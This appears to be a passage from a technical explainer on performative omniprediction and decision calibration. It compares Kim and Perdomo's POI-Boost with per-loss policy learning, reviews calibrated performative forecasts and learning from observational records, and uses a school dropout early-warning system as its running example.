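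Kim and Perdomo say that they did not aim for the tightest bounds, and a better method may need less data. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) proved that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction for ordinary prediction, so algorithms that go through multicalibration use more data than necessary. POI-Boost also reaches its goal through a stronger property, though not the one they analysed. Their result is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that the 1/ε⁴ comes partly from the method.

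Kim and Perdomo's claim of efficiency also needs some qualification. Given a fast learner for H, the running time grows only with a power of log |H|, so H can be very large. But the time also grows in direct proportion to the number of losses, because the algorithm tests them one by one. Planning for changes in the mix of people adds more losses, so a district that considers twenty possible costs per flag and five possible future populations has a hundred to test. Importance weights also increase ℓmax. The weight of 50 in the earlier example multiplies ℓmax⁴, and with it the bound on trial records, by more than six million.

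### Would one rule per loss do as well?

A district with a list of losses and data from a trial could fit a separate rule for each loss. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes a large literature on this task, known as policy learning, which Charles Manski's work popularised in econometrics from 2004. For each loss, the analyst uses inverse propensity weighting to estimate the expected loss of every rule in H, then picks the one with the lowest estimate.

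Kim and Perdomo do not compare their algorithm with this alternative, but much of the comparison follows from their sampling bound. Once all the estimates are within ε of the truth, the chosen rule's true loss is at most its estimated loss plus ε. Its estimated loss is no higher than that of the best rule in H, which is at most ε above that rule's true loss. The chosen rule's true loss is therefore within 2ε of the best rule's, the same guarantee that the omnipredictor gives. In the running example, the same 63,400 records are enough for all ten losses, while POI-Boost could need millions of records in the worst case. The difference reflects the general rate for policy learning. According to *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018), when the assignment probabilities are known, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so the data requirement grows as 1/ε² rather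 than 1/ε⁴.

Separate fitting is also simpler to compute. It relies on the same kind of learner as POI-Boost, which calls the learner twice per loss in every round. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) aims to fit a rule with a small constant number of calls.

Another argument for fitting rules directly is that it does not require an accurate model of outcomes. As *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) notes, inverse propensity weighting requires only accurate knowledge of how past decisions were made, though its variance is higher. A better model of outcomes also does not always lead to better decisions. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) explains that a model may improve mainly on decisions that the resulting rule rarely picks. POI-Boost is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary outcome model because it uses inverse propensity weighting to test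 the rules that its own model recommends, but these tests need new data in every round.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) presents omniprediction in general as more efficient than training a model from scratch for each task, and as robust to changes in the loss. For POI-Boost and a short list of losses, the efficiency claim looks wrong. The robustness claim is also weaker than it sounds, because the guarantee covers only losses on the list, and the district could have fitted rules for those in advance. Perdomo's dissertation likens the algorithm's output to a "menu" of optimal rules from which decision-makers can choose, but fitting ten rules separately would also give them a menu.

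A single predictor has clearer advantages over a collection of separate rules when the list of losses is long, because the collection grows with every loss added while the bound on the predictor's size stays the same. A superintendent can also use the predictor to see why a recommendation changes, by working out the cost per flag at which the advice for a student would reverse, though its figures for individuals are only a guide.

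The predictor is most useful when the mix of people may change. Suppose that flagging helps students in towns and harms those in the countryside, and that H contains only the rules "flag everyone" and "flag no one". The better rule depends on how many students live in each place. An analyst who fits rules from H would have to fit one for each possible mix, and the district would have to find out its mix before choosing one. If the analyst listed those mixes during training, the single rule f̃_ℓ does at most 2ε worse than the better rule in H on any of them, and may do better.

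## Limits of the result: unlisted objectives, calibrated forecasts and data without a trial

POI-Boost covers only the losses on the analyst's list and needs data from a randomised trial. A district may have an objective that isn't on the list, and it may have only records of its past decisions.

### Objectives that nobody listed

Kim and Perdomo show that one model can cover every loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on the decision and the outcome, not on who the person is. They call such losses input-oblivious. Squared error and the steering loss 1 − y are input-oblivious, and so is 1 − y plus a penalty c per flag, for every c, once the analyst rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. A loss that counts a dropout from a poor family twice is not input-oblivious, and neither are the weighted losses used to prepare a model for a new mix of students, because their weights depend on x.

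The model has to meet two conditions. The first is multiaccuracy, which requires

|E[(p̃(x, ŷ) − p*(x, ŷ)) · 1{h(x) = ŷ}]| ≤ ε for every h in H and every ŷ in Ŷ.

For a rule that flags students with poor attendance, the model must be right on average about how those students would do if flagged, and right on average about how everyone else would do if not flagged. The formula contains no loss. An input-oblivious loss has only two values for each decision, one for each outcome, so a rule's average loss depends only on how many people receive each decision and how often the outcome is then 1. A multiaccurate model estimates these frequencies well, so it meets performative OI for the whole family. Searching H for a failure takes 2|Ŷ| calls to the cost-sensitive learner per round, however many losses there are, whereas POI-Boost makes two calls for every loss.

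The second condition, decision calibration, applies the same requirement to the rules f̃_ℓ that the model itself recommends, for every input-oblivious loss ℓ. Kim and Perdomo state that a model which meets both conditions with error ε is a performative omnipredictor for all these losses with error 4ε. That figure is right for two decisions. With more, the errors for different decisions can add up, and the argument gives 2|Ŷ|ε. Suppose a rule assigns each of ten decisions to a tenth of the students, and the model overestimates everyone's chance of graduating by 0.1. The error in the multiaccuracy formula is then 0.01 for each decision, but the model's estimate of the dropout rate is off by 0.1.

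Because the guarantee covers every cost c at once, a district with only 200 tutors can raise c until the derived rule flags 200 students. Any benchmark rule that flags 200 or fewer has no higher flagging costs, so the guarantee implies that its dropout rate can't be much lower than the derived rule's. The setting doesn't allow students to compete for help, and here they don't, because every flagged student gets a tutor.

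Gopalan and colleagues obtained omnipredictors from multicalibration in ordinary prediction, but extending full calibration directly to outcome performativity would mean checking far more groups. Ordinary calibration sorts people by their predicted probability and checks each group. Under outcome performativity, the best decision depends on a vector of predictions, one for each decision in Ŷ, so the direct extension would have to sort people by that vector. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, ordinary calibration has 11 groups to check, while the performative version has 121 with two decisions and about 26 billion with ten.

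Decision calibration requires much less than full calibration. Each student can be placed on a chart by two predictions, the chance of graduating with a flag and the chance without one. Ana would be at (0.80, 0.60). For any input-oblivious loss, the derived rule divides this chart with a straight line and flags the students on one side. Decision calibration requires checking only the averages on the two sides of each such line, rather than every point on the chart.

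No one has to list every loss, but the algorithm has to find one for which the model fails, and the search Kim and Perdomo describe is slow. An input-oblivious loss is a list of 2|Ŷ| numbers, two for each possible decision, and the obvious method is to try every list on a grid. With steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1, there are 14,641 such losses for two decisions and about 7 × 10²⁰ for ten. Kim and Perdomo prove that a small model exists, because each correction only has to store the numbers that define the failing loss, but they leave a faster way to find the model as an open question.

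For a school that only chooses whether to flag, this limitation is mild. The analyst could give POI-Boost all 14,641 losses, and the superintendent could round any new input-oblivious loss to the nearest one on the list. Rounding would add at most 0.1 to the error, which is a lot, but reducing that to 0.02 would take nearly 6.8 million losses.

Recent work on ordinary omniprediction has mainly reduced the data needed. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, proved that a deterministic omnipredictor needs a number of records that grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the losses and benchmark rules. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim had reached this rate in 2025, but with a randomised predictor, which can give two identical people different predictions. One earlier deterministic method had a bound that grew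 as 1/ε¹⁰, which is about ten trillion at ε = 0.05, compared with 400 for 1/ε².

Removing the randomness is hard because it can break calibration, as an example from Noarov and Roth shows. Half of the people always have outcome 0 and half always have outcome 1. A randomised predictor gives each person in the first half a prediction of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 2/3. It swaps these probabilities for the second half. A third of those who receive 1/3 have outcome 1, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If the predictor must give everyone within a half the same one of these two predictions, its calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's method avoids the problem by using the data on common kinds of people to restrict the predictions those people can receive.

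These theorems assume that predictions don't affect outcomes, so they don't lower POI-Boost's data requirement. Perdomo has applied related tools, online calibration algorithms, to outcome performativity. These algorithms require no trial but give a weaker guarantee.

### Forecasts that stay calibrated

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, responded in 1954 by proving that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be calibrated, but they did not explain how to find such forecasts. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can always find them.

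In this paper the decision is the forecast itself, which can be any number p between 0 and 1. The outcome may respond to it in any way, including sudden jumps. A forecasting rule is performatively multicalibrated if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection,

where y is the outcome that follows the forecast p. If the only test is the constant 1, the average forecast must match the overall frequency of the outcome. Other tests can pick out particular groups of people or particular forecasts.

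Perdomo's method relies on algorithms that forecast one case after another and stay calibrated even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The guarantee therefore also holds when people react to forecasts, since they cannot do more damage than such an adversary. One of these algorithms, K29, adds up its past errors y − p, giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one. The weights also depend on the candidate forecast, and K29 chooses a forecast for which the weighted errors sum to zero. If none exists, it predicts 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the sum. After n cases, Perdomo turns the algorithm into a fixed forecasting rule that, for each new person, picks at random one of the n rules the algorithm used on those cases.

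The calibration error shrinks as 1/√n, the best possible rate. But in the form Perdomo analyses, the algorithm has to see each outcome before it makes the next forecast. That would be impractical for a school district, which may wait years to learn whether a student graduates.

Perdomo shows that the forecasting rule is also performatively stable under squared error, up to 2ε, if the tests include p − 1/2 and h(x) − 1/2 for every benchmark rule h. Earlier methods for finding stable rules required outcomes to respond smoothly to the forecast. This condition often fails in schools, for instance when counsellors give extra attention to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off.

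But a stable rule can be a poor one. Perdomo gives an example in which forecasts can be nearly perfectly calibrated and still have almost the worst possible accuracy. Everyone in the example has the same features and responds to forecasts in the same way. The chance of the outcome is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher.

| Forecast p | Chance of the outcome | Expected squared error |
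|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.2501 |
| 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.2500 |
| 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.0100 |

No single forecast is exactly right, because the true chance always differs from it by 0.01. But if a coin toss chooses between forecasts of 0.500 and 0.501, the average forecast and the average chance of the outcome are both 0.5005. Only a test that treats the two forecasts differently could detect a fault, and a test that varies continuously with the forecast p treats them almost the same. As the second forecast moves closer to 0.5, the error any such test can detect shrinks towards zero. Yet the squared error is about 0.25, within 0.0001 of the highest value any forecast can have, while always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 has a squared error of only 0.01.

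Stricter calibration makes matters worse. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, every forecast in the table passes every test whose values lie between −1 and 1. As the tolerance shrinks, the tests reject forecasts of 0 and 1, and eventually only forecasts close to 0.5 remain. Squared error also does not settle whether to predict 0 or 1. If the outcome is graduation, predicting 1 leads 99 per cent of students to graduate and predicting 0 leads 1 per cent to graduate, but both predictions are equally accurate.

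The example is deliberately extreme, since its forecasts almost completely fulfil themselves. It proves that calibration can't guarantee a good choice of forecast, but it doesn't show how often real calibrated forecasts are this poor.

Kim and Perdomo's 2023 result avoids this problem because it tests a model of Nature instead of a forecast. Suppose the available decisions are to predict 0, 0.5 or 1, and H contains the three rules that always make the same prediction. A model that meets performative OI must estimate the loss of all three, so its estimates would show that predicting 1 is much more accurate than predicting 0.5. Calibration tests compare a forecast only with the outcomes that follow it. When all forecasts are close to 0.5, those outcomes don't show what would happen after a forecast of 1. A randomised trial can show this because it includes decisions that the current rule would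 never make.

### Learning from ordinary records

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues asked when an institution can learn the effect of its predictions from ordinary records instead of a trial. In general it can't, because most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose a district has flagged every student who missed a fifth of their classes. Its records contain no unflagged students with that attendance, so an analyst can't separate the effect of the flag from the effect of poor attendance.

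They identify three situations in which an analyst can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it. The first is when the predictions contain some randomness, such as noise added to protect privacy. The second is when the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If that relationship is linear and the score is not, outcomes that follow the score's curve show its effect. The third is when predictions take only a few values but features vary continuously. If students just above and just below the cut-off for being flagged are nearly alike, a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is due to the flag. Applying that result to students far from the cut-off requires further assumptions.

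In each case, the institution must have recorded its predictions along with the features and outcomes. A model trained without those predictions can become less accurate when the prediction system changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the added error for a simple case in which raising the prediction by one unit raises the outcome by α. The squared error increases by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If α is 0.5 and every prediction changes by 0.2, the increase is 0.01.

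Randomness is the most useful of the three conditions for performative omnipredictors, because the other two restrict how outcomes may depend on features and predictions, whereas Kim and Perdomo allow p* to take any form. If everyone had a known chance of receiving each prediction, the records amount to a randomized trial with unequal probabilities, and inverse propensity weighting still works. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from other observational data to future work.

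Before paying for a large trial, an institution may want to check whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. Brandon Gower-Winter and Georg Krempl propose a test for this in *Actions Have Consequences*. It assigns one of two predictions to each person at random and compares how often the outcome is 1 in the two groups. If these frequencies are α₀ and α₁, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.841 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

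people, where 3.841 is the threshold of a chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level. Detecting the difference between 50 and 60 per cent takes about 190 people per group, and between 50 and 51 per cent about 19,200. These figures are optimistic. At that size the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many people.

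Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied the test to data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. Position had a tiny but statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section and no detectable effect in the women's. The test detected the men's effect in only 52 per cent of repeated samples of 100,000 from that section's data.

A more serious weakness is that the test compares averages over everyone, so it can miss large effects that cancel. In the ±1 example with β = 0.25, the decision changes everyone's chance of outcome 1 by 50 percentage points, but in opposite directions for the two halves of the population. Both groups in the trial then average 50 per cent, and no sample size would reveal a difference. If the analyst first splits people by x, the formula gives a required sample of only eight people per decision in each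 half. But with many features, the analyst may not know which split to try. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a negative result does not rule out an effect.

In practice, early warning systems may not record what schools do with a score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features to give educators a risk score for students in grades 6 to 9. The department gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on the help students received as a result.

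Without such data, the score is the only decision an analyst can study. The same score might lead to tutoring in one school, a phone call home in another and nothing in a third. Even a trial that randomised the scores would measure only the effect of how schools currently respond to them. To learn which students benefit from tutoring, the state would have to record who received it, and preferably assign some places by lot.
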